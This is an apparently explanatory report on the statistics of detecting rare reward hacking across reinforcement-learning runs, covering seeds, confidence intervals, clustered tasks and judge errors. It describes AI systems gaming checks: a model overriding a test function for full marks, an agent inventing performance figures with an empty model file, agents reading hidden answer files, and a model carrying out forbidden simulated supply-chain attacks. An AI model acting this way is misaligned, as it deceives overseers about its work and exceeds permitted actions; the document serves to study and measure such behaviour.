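# Statistical Power for Detecting Rare Exploitation Behavior Across Reinforcement Learning Runs

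## Runs, episodes and the two questions a comparison can ask

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a stated size when that difference exists. Researchers use it to decide how large an experiment has to be. It matters when they want to know whether one training method makes a language model cheat at its tasks more often than another. The cheating may be rare, perhaps one attempt in a hundred, and training the same starting model twice with the same method can produce one model that cheats and one that doesn't. An experimenter can therefore collect thousands of test results and still know very little about how the two methods compare.

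### Training by reinforcement, and by imitation

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, which depends on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. Because the draws are random, a model given the same problem twice will usually write two different answers.

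Reinforcement learning makes use of that variety. The training program gives the model a problem, samples several attempts, scores each one, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It then repeats this with other problems. In *Steering RL Training*, an open-source experiment on the small model Qwen3-4B, the problems were programming exercises from the Leetcode website. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and training lasted 200 rounds of adjustment.

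The algorithm there was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each attempt's score with the scores of other attempts at the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts pass the tests and score 1, while the other 12 score 0, so the average is 0.25. The algorithm makes the passing attempts, which are 0.75 above the average, more likely and the failing attempts, which are 0.25 below it, less likely. (The usual version also divides these differences by the spread of the scores.) If all 16 attempts score the same, the problem contributes nothing to the update. Because the calculation uses only the score, an attempt that scored 1 through a trick is reinforced as much as one that solved the problem.

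Distillation instead trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher writes answers to many problems, and the training program adjusts the student to make each token of those answers more probable. In plain distillation, the student receives no scores. If the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, the student can learn its ways of cheating as well as its skills, although the people who collect the answers can discard those in which the teacher cheated.

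A training regime is a complete recipe, consisting of a starting model, data, an algorithm and settings. A run is one execution of that recipe and ends in one trained model. The seed, which is the number that starts the computer's random number generator, changes from one run to the next. It typically determines the order of the problems, the starting values of any newly added weights, and the random draws behind each sampled attempt. Nobody cares about these details in themselves, but they can affect the result because in reinforcement learning the model trains on its own attempts. In *Steering RL Training*, one variant of the recipe produced a cheating model in just one run out of three.

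### What exploitation looks like

Environment exploitation, which many authors call reward hacking, means getting credit for a task through a flaw in the environment or its grader instead of doing the task. The coding exercises in *Steering RL Training* had a deliberate flaw of this kind. The environment checked each solution by calling `run_tests()`, which held the test cases. The prompt included the function's name but said nothing about changing it. However, a solution could replace the function by defining its own `run_tests()`. A model that couldn't solve the exercise could therefore submit broken code with a `run_tests()` that did nothing, and receive full marks.

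Before training, Qwen3-4B did this or tried to in 0.09% of answers, about one in 1,100. After training with the flaw in place, it exploited the flaw in about 79% of test answers, while models trained on the same exercises without the flaw stayed near 0%. In a further 14% of answers, which the experimenters did not count as exploits, the trained model replaced the function but also solved the exercise correctly.

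Language model agents, which run commands and edit files over many steps, have more opportunities to do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to prepare data, train a small predictive model and evaluate it. The submission checker verified that a report contained three performance figures and that a model file existed. The agent read the checker's code, made up three plausible figures, and submitted them with an empty model file. Thaman also counts episodes in which the agent cheated but still got the right answer, so his rates and those in *Steering RL Training* measure slightly different things.

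An episode is one attempt by a trained model at one task, from prompt to final result. A model's exploitation rate is the probability that it exploits in an episode drawn from a stated set of tasks, and the rate is defined only for that set. An exploiting run is a run whose rate exceeds a threshold the experimenters fixed in advance.

### False alarms and misses

An experimenter can't observe an exploitation rate directly. She has only counts, say 6 exploits in 200 episodes from one model and 2 in 200 from another, and must decide whether the gap reflects a real difference in rates. To help her decide, a statistical test assumes the two rates are equal and calculates the probability, called the p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. For these counts, the p-value is about 28% by Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, so a gap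 this large would be fairly common even if the rates were equal.

The experimenter declares a difference only if the p-value falls below a line drawn beforehand, the significance level, usually 5% and sometimes 1%. She can go wrong in two ways:

- A false positive is a declared difference where none exists. If the test's assumptions hold, the significance level caps how often this happens when there is truly nothing to find.
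- A false negative is a real difference that the test misses. Power is one minus the probability of a false negative.

Power increases with the size of the true difference and the amount of data, and decreases with noisier data or a stricter significance level. Researchers often aim for 80% power. At 20% power, a test misses a real difference four times in five, so finding "no significant difference" is very weak evidence that two things are alike.

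When every run with the flaw ends up exploiting most of the time and the runs without it end near zero, as in the basic comparison of *Steering RL Training*, the flaw's effect is clear without a power calculation. The effect is harder to detect when the behavior is rare and only some runs learn it.

The test's main assumption is that the data are independent draws from the population the experimenter wants to study. Whether episodes meet this assumption depends on the question she is asking.

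### This model, or this way of making models?

"Does A exploit more than B?" can be a question about two finished models or about two training regimes. If A and B are finished models, each episode is a new sample of one model's behavior, and more episodes give a firmer answer. If they are training regimes, the question is whether one tends to produce models that exploit more. Each run is then a single sample from its regime, and more episodes from the same model measure that run more precisely without increasing the number of runs sampled.

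In September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, compared how often finished models attacked targets outside the permitted scope of a security test, a behavior related to exploiting a grader but distinct from it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the institute used language models to simulate the test scenarios in full, so that nothing real was harmed, and switched off the filters that normally block such activity. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of simulated attempts, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, both earlier OpenAI models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). (The article calls these attempts "runs"; this report calls them episodes.) Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps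 GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* notes that GPT-5.5 faced a smaller set of tests, so its zero deserves less weight than the other two figures.

With a reasonable number of episodes, a gap of 23 percentage points between Astra and Sol is enough to show that the two models differ in these scenarios, but the gap may not hold in others. AISI's main stated limitation is that a model may behave differently after noticing signs of a simulation. OpenAI's safety overview of Astra reports the opposite ordering for browsing and office work, where Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions.

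Comparing finished models is the right basis for deciding whether to release Astra, because customers will use this particular model. But the 29.2% is weak evidence about OpenAI's training recipe. If OpenAI trained Astra again from a new seed, the second model might also attack in about 29% of episodes, or it might attack in 10% or 50%. Running more episodes with the existing Astra couldn't tell us which.

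The two questions are easy to confuse when models are labeled by their training methods. Thaman tested 13 finished models and focused on two from DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero. They share an architecture and the first stage of training, on large amounts of text. V3 then learned mainly from example answers, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement. V3 exploited in 0.6% of evaluations (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). This is very strong evidence that these two models differ.

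The comparison doesn't establish whether reinforcement learning made the difference. Thaman calls it observational because the two models differ in their whole later training, not only in the use of reinforcement, and he says that generalizing beyond this pair needs further controlled comparisons. Even if reinforcement were the only difference, there would still be one model on each side. He also points out that the gap has the same direction in all four families of tasks, and puts the probability of this happening by chance below 1 in 100,000 if the families are independent. This is reasonable evidence about the two models, but it adds much less about the two training methods because all four families tested the same two models. If R1-Zero happened to be an unlucky run, it would probably look bad in all four.

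His comparison across companies bears more directly on the methods. At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek alike, the models that lean more on reinforcement-trained reasoning had the higher exploit rates. That makes four companies. If each direction were equally likely, four out of four would come up by luck one time in sixteen, which is suggestive and a long way from 1 in 100,000. (The companies' models also differ in capability and training data, as Thaman acknowledges.)

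### A hypothetical comparison

An invented example makes the arithmetic easier to follow, and the later sections return to it. A team wants to compare two regimes. Under the first, it trains models directly with reinforcement learning. Under the second, it trains a teacher with reinforcement learning and distills a student from it, with a new teacher for every student, so that each student is a separate run of the whole recipe. (Ten students of one teacher would all share whatever that teacher happened to learn.)

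In both regimes a run ends in one of two states: the model exploits in 0% of episodes or in 10%. Of the directly trained runs, 30% end at 10%; of the distilled runs, 10% do. The mean exploitation rates are therefore

0.30 × 10% = 3% for direct training, and 0.10 × 10% = 1% for distillation.

All these numbers are made up to illustrate the arithmetic. Real runs would not fall so neatly into two groups.

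By construction, direct training is three times as bad on average. Yet no individual model in either regime has a rate of 3% or 1%. Suppose the team trains one model under each regime and tests both on so many episodes that it learns their rates exactly. Four outcomes are possible:

| Directly trained model | Distilled student | Probability | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.70 × 0.90 = 63% | none |
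| 10% | 0% | 0.30 × 0.90 = 27% | direct training worse by 10 points |
| 0% | 10% | 0.70 × 0.10 = 7% | distillation worse by 10 points |
| 10% | 10% | 0.30 × 0.10 = 3% | none |

So the team sees no difference two times in three, and gets the right ordering only 27% of the time. When it sees a gap, the gap is always 10 points, five times the true 2-point difference between the means. About one gap in five (7 out of 34) points the wrong way. None of this comes from measurement error, since the team knows both models perfectly.

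False positives are just as much of a problem. Suppose the team trains two models under the *same* regime, direct training, and compares them as if they came from different regimes. The probability that one ends at 0% and the other at 10% is 2 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 42%. When that happens, a test on a thousand episodes from each model will almost always detect the difference, with a tiny p-value. The two models do differ, but concluding that the regimes differ would be a false positive. The team would make this error in 42% of such comparisons, even though it set its significance level at 5%.

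## How many episodes it takes to measure a rare behavior in one model

Even in a single finished model, a rare behavior takes a lot of testing to measure. Suppose an experimenter runs n episodes, each on a different task, and the model exploits in each with probability p. (Assume for now that she labels every episode correctly.) The number of exploits then follows the binomial distribution, under which the probability of exactly k exploits is

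C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. The average count is np. With a rate of 1% and 200 episodes the average is 2, but 13% of such tests would turn up no exploits at all and 5% would turn up five or more. The same model could score 0% one day and 2.5% the next.

### What a count of zero rules out

The probability of seeing no exploits in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test, set this probability to 5% and solve for p. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

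p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes n episodes without exploiting, the experimenter can be 95% confident that its exploitation rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 200 such episodes, the upper bound is 1.5%, and with 3,000 it is 0.1%. Qwen3-4B exploited in 0.09% of answers before training, so an experimenter would need about 3,300 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it exploit at least once.

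Published zeros often rest on far fewer. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, had language model agents play text games such as Wordle and Sudoku with access to a mock file system. In 11 of the games they hid the solution in a file, and software recorded a hack whenever the agent read it. Each model played every game in five sessions of three rounds, which makes 55 sessions. GPT-5.4 hacked in 0% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 1.8%, which is one session in 55. By the rule of three, GPT-5.4's true rate could be as high as 5.5%, so these results give no reason to think that the two models differ. (Even 5.5% is optimistic, because it treats five sessions of the same game as independent.)

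### Intervals from a handful of exploits

When there are some exploits, the usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range that the experimenter computes by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook version starts from the observed rate p̂ = k/n and its standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n).

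The normal-approximation confidence interval for an exploit rate relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that an average of many independent results is approximately normally distributed (a bell curve). The approximation is poor when there are few exploits. For 2 exploits in 200 episodes, the 95% interval runs from −0.38% to 2.38%, even though a rate can't be negative. For 0 in 200, the standard error is zero, so the interval is the single point 0%, which wrongly implies that the rate is known exactly.

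Three other methods avoid these problems:

- The Wilson interval goes through the candidate rates and keeps those from which the observed rate is less than 1.96 standard errors away. It computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed one, so it doesn't collapse when the count is zero.
- The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. It drops a candidate rate if a count as high as the observed one, or as low, would have less than a 2.5% chance under it.
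- The Beta posterior is Bayesian. The experimenter starts with a prior, here one that treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and updates it on the data. The result is a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, and she reports its middle 95%.

The table shows all four applied to tests of 200 episodes. Its last column gives the coverage, which is the share of such tests in which the interval would contain the true rate if that rate were 1%.

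| Method | 0 exploits in 200 | 2 exploits in 200 | Coverage at a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0% to 0% | −0.38% to 2.38% | 86.5% |
| Wilson | 0% to 1.88% | 0.27% to 3.57% | 94.8% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0% to 1.83% | 0.12% to 3.57% | 98.4% |
| Beta posterior | 0.01% to 1.82% | 0.31% to 3.55% | 94.8% |

(The upper limits for zero exploits exceed the 1.5% from the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% error at each end.)

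The normal interval fails mainly because it never contains the true rate in the 13% of tests that find no exploits. Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate, but its intervals are wider as a result. The choice among the last three rows has little effect on the upper limit, which is usually the figure of interest in a safety test. It matters more for a claim that the rate is at least some value, since the lower limits differ by a factor of more than two.

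Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that the normal interval's coverage is erratic and warned that the textbook rules for when it is safe "cannot be trusted". For small samples they recommend the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval. The Jeffreys interval is taken from a Beta posterior whose prior puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%. If the behavior appears in 2 of 200 episodes, the Jeffreys interval runs from 0.21% to 3.17%.

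Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reached a similar conclusion for language models in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. They simulated tests with 3 to 100 questions. At 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals, which rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), contained the true score 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed data, also fell short, and they recommend Wilson or Beta posterior intervals instead. Their main simulation drew true scores evenly between 0 and 100%, so few were near 1%. As the table shows, the shortfall can be much larger for rare behaviors.

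### How many episodes a comparison needs

To compare two models, the experimenter tests each on n episodes and looks at the difference between the observed rates. Its standard error is

SE = √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/n).

At a 5% significance level she declares a difference if the gap exceeds 1.96 SE. The observed gap varies around the true one, so if the true gap were exactly 1.96 SE she would succeed only half the time. For 80% power it has to lie a further 0.84 SE out, because a normally distributed quantity falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average only 20% of the time. Setting p₁ − p₂ equal to 2.80 SE and solving for n gives

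n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where 7.85 is 2.80 squared, before rounding. The number of episodes per model is then:

| Rates | Episodes per model | Expected exploits, both models together |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 3% | about 770 | 31 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,300 | 69 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | about 23,500 | 71 |

The last column explains most of the pattern. When both rates are small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the bracket is roughly p₁ + p₂. Halving both rates halves the bracket but divides the squared gap by four, so n doubles. For 0.5% against 1.5%, n is about 1,550. The expected number of exploits hardly changes because it depends almost entirely on the ratio of the two rates. An experimenter needs about 30 exploits to detect a threefold difference and about 70 to detect a twofold one, and must run more episodes to collect them when the behavior is rarer.

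These figures are slightly too low because the formula also uses the normal approximation. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and would need about 100 more episodes per model to distinguish 1% from 3%. The earlier example, which found 6 exploits against 2 in 200 episodes per model, had at most 30% power if the true rates were 3% and 1%.

A common target for test size is 1,000 questions, which comes from *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024). Miller calculated that 969 questions give 80% power to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose scores on individual questions are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. (The calculation seems to contain a slip. Miller assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' scores, which makes the variance of the difference 1/12, but uses 1/9. The corrected answer is about 730.) The target makes sense for accuracy scores, but for rare exploitation,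 a 3-point gap may be larger than either model's whole rate. A thousand episodes per model would detect a difference between exploitation rates of 1% and 3% about 89% of the time, but between 1% and 2% only 45% of the time.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

So far, every episode has been on a different task. But good tasks are expensive to build, so experimenters usually run each one several times, and exploitation tends to concentrate in particular tasks. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, describes one task on which OpenAI's o3 eventually hacked in every attempt. Hacking was also over 43 times more common in RE-Bench, the suite that included this task, than in another suite, HCAST. METR suggests that this may be because o3 could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench tasks.

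Suppose an experimenter runs 20 tasks 10 times each, and the model exploits in all 10 attempts at one task and never in the others. That is 10 exploits in 200 episodes, or 5%. The ordinary formula gives a standard error of 1.5 percentage points. But the nine repeats of the exploited task added no information, so she effectively observed one exploitable task out of 20.

Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which he takes from the social sciences. Write s for an episode's result (1 for an exploit, 0 otherwise) and s̄ for the average over all n episodes. Then, up to a negligible correction,

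SE² = (1/n²) × Σ over tasks of [Σ over attempts at the task of (s − s̄)]².

The inner sum sums the deviations within a task before squaring. Positive and negative deviations tend to cancel if attempts at a task are independent, but they add up if the attempts agree. In the example, the exploited task contributes (10 × 0.95)² = 90.25 and each of the other 19 contributes (10 × 0.05)² = 0.25. The total is 95, so the standard error is √95/200, or 4.9 points, the same as the ordinary formula gives for one exploit in 20 episodes.

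Such corrections can be large. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that correcting for clustering by passage tripled the standard error, so the test was only as precise as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the correction increased the standard error by 10%. The same arithmetic applies to episodes that cluster by training run, which a later section covers.

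### When a new task is worth more than another attempt

Let x be the model's exploitation rate on a particular task. With T tasks and K attempts at each, the variance of the overall estimate (the square of its standard error) is

[Var(x) + E(x(1 − x))/K] / T.

Var(x) measures how much the rate varies from task to task, and E(x(1 − x)) is the average variance of a single attempt within a task. More attempts per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. If every task had the same rate, Var(x) would be zero and repeating a task would be as informative as trying a new one. If the model always exploited some tasks and never exploited the others, repeats would add no information.

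Most cases are probably somewhere in between. For example, if a model exploits 10% of tasks in 30% of attempts and never exploits the rest, its overall rate is 3%, Var(x) = 0.0081 and E(x(1 − x)) = 0.021. With 200 episodes, the standard error is 1.2 points for one attempt at each of 200 tasks, and 2.3 points for ten attempts at each of 20 tasks. Even unlimited attempts at the 20 tasks would only reduce it to 2.0 points, about the same as one attempt at each of 72 tasks.

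There is also a 12% chance that none of the 20 tasks is exploitable. In that case she sees 200 clean episodes and concludes from the rule of three that the rate is below 1.5%, when it is 3%. To be safe after a clean test, she should count tasks instead of episodes, which gives a much weaker bound of 3/20, or 15%.

For a fixed number of episodes, new tasks are at least as good as repeats. Repeats make sense when new tasks are expensive. The best number of attempts per task is √(c × E(x(1 − x))/Var(x)), where c is the cost of a new task divided by the cost of one attempt. In the example, with c = 10, this is about five. Repeats also make sense when the experimenter cares only about the tasks she has, because her uncertainty then comes only from the randomness of the attempts and not from which tasks she picked.

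*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) shows how large that randomness can be on a small test. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, including one with only 30 questions and one with 40, and a single model's scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points between repetitions. They call each repetition a seed, but the seed here affects only how the finished model samples its answers. Averaging at least 10 repetitions, as they recommend, gives a stable score on the 30-question test, but a different 30 questions could still give a different score.

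Lowering the temperature reduces randomness by making a model favor its most probable tokens, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behavior under study. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most probable token, so an exploit that appears in one attempt out of a hundred will usually disappear.

Comparing two models on the same tasks takes almost no extra work. Miller recommends analyzing the difference between the models task by task, which removes the variation they share. Suppose both models exploit the same 10% of tasks, one in 30% of attempts at those tasks and the other in 10%, so their overall rates are 3% and 1%. Pairing then reduces the number of tasks needed to detect the difference from about 770 to about 660. The reduction is modest because, with one attempt per task, most of the variation comes from randomness in individual attempts, which the models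 don't share.

Adding tasks doesn't reduce errors that come from other sources, such as the agent's scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and carries out its commands. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analyzed about 30,000 attempts from 22 agent benchmarks and estimated, on a scale from 0 to 1, how reliably the benchmarks rank the underlying models. Most of the benchmarks had been run with only two or three scaffolds, so even infinitely many similar tasks would have raised reliability by at most about 0.1.

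### Agents that remember earlier games

Episodes can also depend on one another when the agent remembers earlier ones. Roth and colleagues tested this with Wordle, again hiding the answer in a file. Three models (GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) each played 20 series of 10 games, and the agent kept its memory of earlier games throughout a series. The models often needed several games to find the file, but after using it once, they almost always used it again.

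An agent that has found the answer file in one game knows where to look in the next, and the paper includes a Gemini reasoning trace along these lines. This explains repeated hacking more simply than calling it "addictive", as the paper does. Under either explanation, the 200 games from one model are closer to 20 independent episodes, one per series, than to 200.

Memory also makes the rate depend on the length of the series. Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of discovering the exploit in each game and uses it in every game afterward. If the experimenter clears its memory after each game, she will measure a rate of 2%. If the agent keeps its memory throughout each series of 10 games, it will exploit in about 10% of games, and 18% of series will contain at least one exploit. All three numbers correctly describe the same agent, so a report has to state which one it uses. Roth and colleagues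 count series with at least one hack. To measure a per-episode rate, the experimenter should either clear the memory between episodes or treat each series as a cluster.

### Where Miller and Bowyer disagree

Both papers recommend reporting error bars with every test result, using paired comparisons, and accounting for clusters. They disagree about when to use the normal approximation. Miller relies on it throughout and considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages over many questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept the approximation for tests with thousands of questions but not for those with fewer than a few hundred.

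The disagreement matters most for clustered data, where the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals don't apply because they assume independent episodes. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of small clustered tests, Miller's clustered standard errors also produced intervals that missed the true value too often. Only a Bayesian model that gives each task its own success rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate, had the right coverage at every sample size. This comparison somewhat favors the Bayesian method, because the data were simulated from the kind of model it assumes. But the objection to clustered standard errors holds regardless of the simulations, because the clustered standard error is also zero when no episode contains an exploit.

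For rare exploitation, Bowyer and colleagues are right about the method, but a threshold of "a few hundred datapoints" is too lenient. The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on the number of exploits. The expected count is 2 both for 200 episodes at a true rate of 1% and for 2,000 episodes at 0.1%, and in both cases the nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only 86% of the time. With fewer than four exploits, the interval's lower limit is negative however many episodes the experimenter runs.

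## Errors in labeling an episode as exploitation

The calculations so far assume that the experimenter knows which episodes were exploits. When there are thousands of episodes, they usually have to be labeled by a program. Thaman uses fixed rules that search each episode's log for signs of exploitation, such as reading a file of grader metadata. Other experimenters use a judge, a second language model that reads each episode and labels it. Both methods make mistakes, which matter more when the behavior is rarer.

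### Why half the alarms can be false

Three quantities describe how well a labeler works:

- Sensitivity is the share of exploits that it flags.
- The false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that it flags. (Many papers give the specificity instead, which is one minus this.)
- Precision is the share of flagged episodes that really are exploits.

Write S for the sensitivity, f for the false-positive rate and p for the model's true exploitation rate. The labeler will flag, on average, a share

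q = S × p + f × (1 − p)

of all episodes. Take a labeler with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, and a model that exploits in 1% of episodes. In 1,000 episodes there are 10 exploits, of which the labeler flags 9. It also flags 1% of the 990 honest episodes, which is another 9.9. The observed rate is 1.89%, and more than half of the alarms are false. A model with a true rate of 3% appears at 3.67%, so a threefold difference now looks like a twofold one.

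Precision depends on how common exploits are. For this labeler it is 74% at a true rate of 3%, 48% at 1% and 8% at 0.1%. Precision measured on a test set with many exploits will therefore be higher than precision where exploits are rare. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) describes a test set of 517 synthetic coding transcripts, of which 268 contain a hack. On such a mixture the same labeler would have a precision of 99%. The paper's main result, a "detection rate" of 63% for GPT-5.2, is an F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity. It can't be converted into S and f, so it is little help in predicting how GPT-5.2 would do on a behavior that occurs in 1% of episodes.

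### What the errors cost in episodes

If the labeler treats two models alike, the observed gap between them is (S − f) times the true gap. In the example, 2 points shrink to 1.78. The false alarms also add noise to both rates. Putting the observed rates into the earlier sample-size formula gives the number of episodes per model for 80% power:

| Labeler | 1% against 3% | 0.1% against 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
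| Perfect | about 770 | about 23,500 |
| 90% sensitivity, no false positives | about 850 | about 26,000 |
| 90% sensitivity, 1% false positives | about 1,340 | about 222,000 |
| 60% sensitivity, 0.1% false positives | about 1,400 | about 83,000 |

Missing 10% of exploits reduces statistical power only slightly. Wrongly flagging 1% of episodes without exploitation reduces it much more, and when exploitation rates are near 0.1%, these false positives multiply the required sample size nearly tenfold. A labeler that misses 40% of exploits but rarely raises a false alarm is almost as good for the first comparison as a labeler with both of these error rates, and much better for the second.

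### Correcting the observed rate

The formula for q can be solved for p:

p = (q − f)/(S − f).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns 1.89% back into 1% and 3.67% back into 3%. It divides both the gap and its standard error by 0.89, so it doesn't recover the lost power.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend the correction for language model judges. They also show that the uncorrected rate is too high whenever the true rate is below f/(f + 1 − S). That threshold is 9% for the labeler in the example, so any behavior rarer than that will look more common than it is.

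In practice the experimenter has to estimate S and f from a calibration set, a sample of episodes that humans have also labeled. With m₁ exploits and m₀ honest episodes in that set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × S(1 − S)/m₁] / (S − f)².

When p is small, the last term almost vanishes, so labeling 50 exploits is enough to make the uncertainty about S negligible. The middle term remains. With 200 honest episodes, the uncertainty about f alone contributes a standard error of 0.8 percentage points, nearly as large as the 1% rate she is trying to measure. She would need about 700 honest episodes to reduce that error to the sampling error of a 1,340-episode test.

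Correcting for labeling errors with a smaller calibration set can produce a negative rate. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a classifier that looked for similar pairs of peer-review items wrongly flagged 3 of 94 calibration pairs, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. The corrected rate is therefore negative whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%, and the study replaces these negative values with zero. The correction also can't recover cases that the labeler never flags. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with transaction agents in which the judge flagged nothing. The corrected defect rate was zero or less, although human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects.

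### The Reward Hacking Benchmark's audit

Thaman audited his rules by reading 50 random flagged episodes and 50 random unflagged ones. Three of the flagged episodes were not exploits, which he reports as a 6% false-positive rate. He found no exploits among the unflagged episodes.

Finding 3 errors in 50 flagged episodes means a precision of 94%, not a false-positive rate of 6%. The false-positive rate is the share of honest episodes that get flagged. If it were 6%, even a perfectly honest model would be flagged in about 6% of episodes, but eight of his 13 models had lower exploit rates than that, including two at zero. The actual rate is probably much lower. In his baseline environment the rules flagged 6.5% of episodes, so if 6% of those flags are wrong, the rules wrongly flag about 0.4% of all episodes.

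Even 0.4% matters at the bottom of his table, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 each have a rate of 0.6%. If the errors fell evenly across models, they would account for most of that. There is some reason to suspect this. All three errors were borderline cases of "leakage", in which the agent listed a directory but never used the metadata in it, and leakage is the main exploit category for both models. (R1-Zero's 13.9% is far too high for such errors to explain.)

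He found no exploits in the 50 unflagged episodes he audited, but by the rule of three, up to about 6% of unflagged episodes could still be exploits. That is ten times the lowest nonzero rates he reports. If the share were that high, the rules would be missing almost half of all exploits. To show that fewer than 0.6% of a particular model's unflagged episodes are exploits, he would have to read about 500 of them and find none.

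Thaman calls his rates lower bounds because the rules may miss some exploits. They would be lower bounds if the rules raised no false alarms, but without that guarantee, a rate of 0.6% could be too low or too high.

Other benchmarks have measured missed exploits even less. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) had humans review the solutions flagged by any automated check, spot-checked some of the others, and assumed the rest were clean. GPT-5, as a judge, had no false negatives on the unambiguous problems, but this means only that it missed no exploit that another check had caught.

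### Judges that misread weaker models

A judge can also work well on one model and badly on another. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, AISI, 2026) repeated an Anthropic study of whether models that learn to exploit coding environments also misbehave elsewhere, using open models in place of Claude. The original judges had worked well on Claude, but on the open and smaller models they labeled gibberish, confusion, misread questions, deflection and academic discussion as misalignment.

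In one evaluation, the judge mistook garbled text in the model's private reasoning for strategic planning. Another judge reacted to philosophical discussion of self-preservation even when the model had explicitly rejected the idea. A third treated "I do not have goals" as suspicious.

The AISI team replaced all the judges with a single one, Claude Opus 4.6, and a strict rubric that flags only clear cases such as evil intent, power-seeking or deliberate harm. They also dropped two of the six evaluations: the test about goals, and one that required decoding a simple cipher, on which most of the open models scored 0% because they couldn't decode it. These changes were sensible for removing false positives, but a strict rubric can also lower sensitivity. Measuring that loss would require human labels on the episodes the rubric doesn't flag.

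These judges screened for misalignment in general, not specifically for exploits, but the same problem could easily arise when comparing training regimes. Golechha and colleagues note that reinforcement learning can cause garbled text. A distilled student trained on selected fluent answers may produce less of it. If so, a judge that mistakes gibberish for cheating would flag more honest episodes from the directly trained models than from the student.

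### When errors differ between regimes

Labeling errors can create a gap between two regimes with the same true exploitation rate if the error rates differ between the regimes. Equal error rates only shrink a gap that already exists. Suppose both regimes in the hypothetical comparison had a true rate of 1%, and the judge caught 90% of exploits in each, but its false-positive rate was 3% on directly trained models and 1% on distilled students. The observed rates would be 3.87% and 1.89%. With 1,340 episodes on each side, a test at the 5% level would find a significant difference 87% of the time, and more episodes would raise that percentage.

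Unequal sensitivity can hide a real difference in the same way. Golechha and colleagues compared two runs of the model Olmo-7B that differed only in the KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point during training. Both runs exploited at similar rates, but with the penalty, the model more often reasoned as if it were solving the problem honestly and then cheated. They caution that they haven't run enough seeds to be sure the penalty caused this. A judge that relies on the written reasoning would miss more exploits in the run with the penalty. If directly trained models exploited in 3% of episodes and distilled students in 1%, a judge that caught 31% of the directly trained models' exploits and 90% of the students' would flag about 1.9% of episodes in both groups, assuming a 1% false-positive rate for each.

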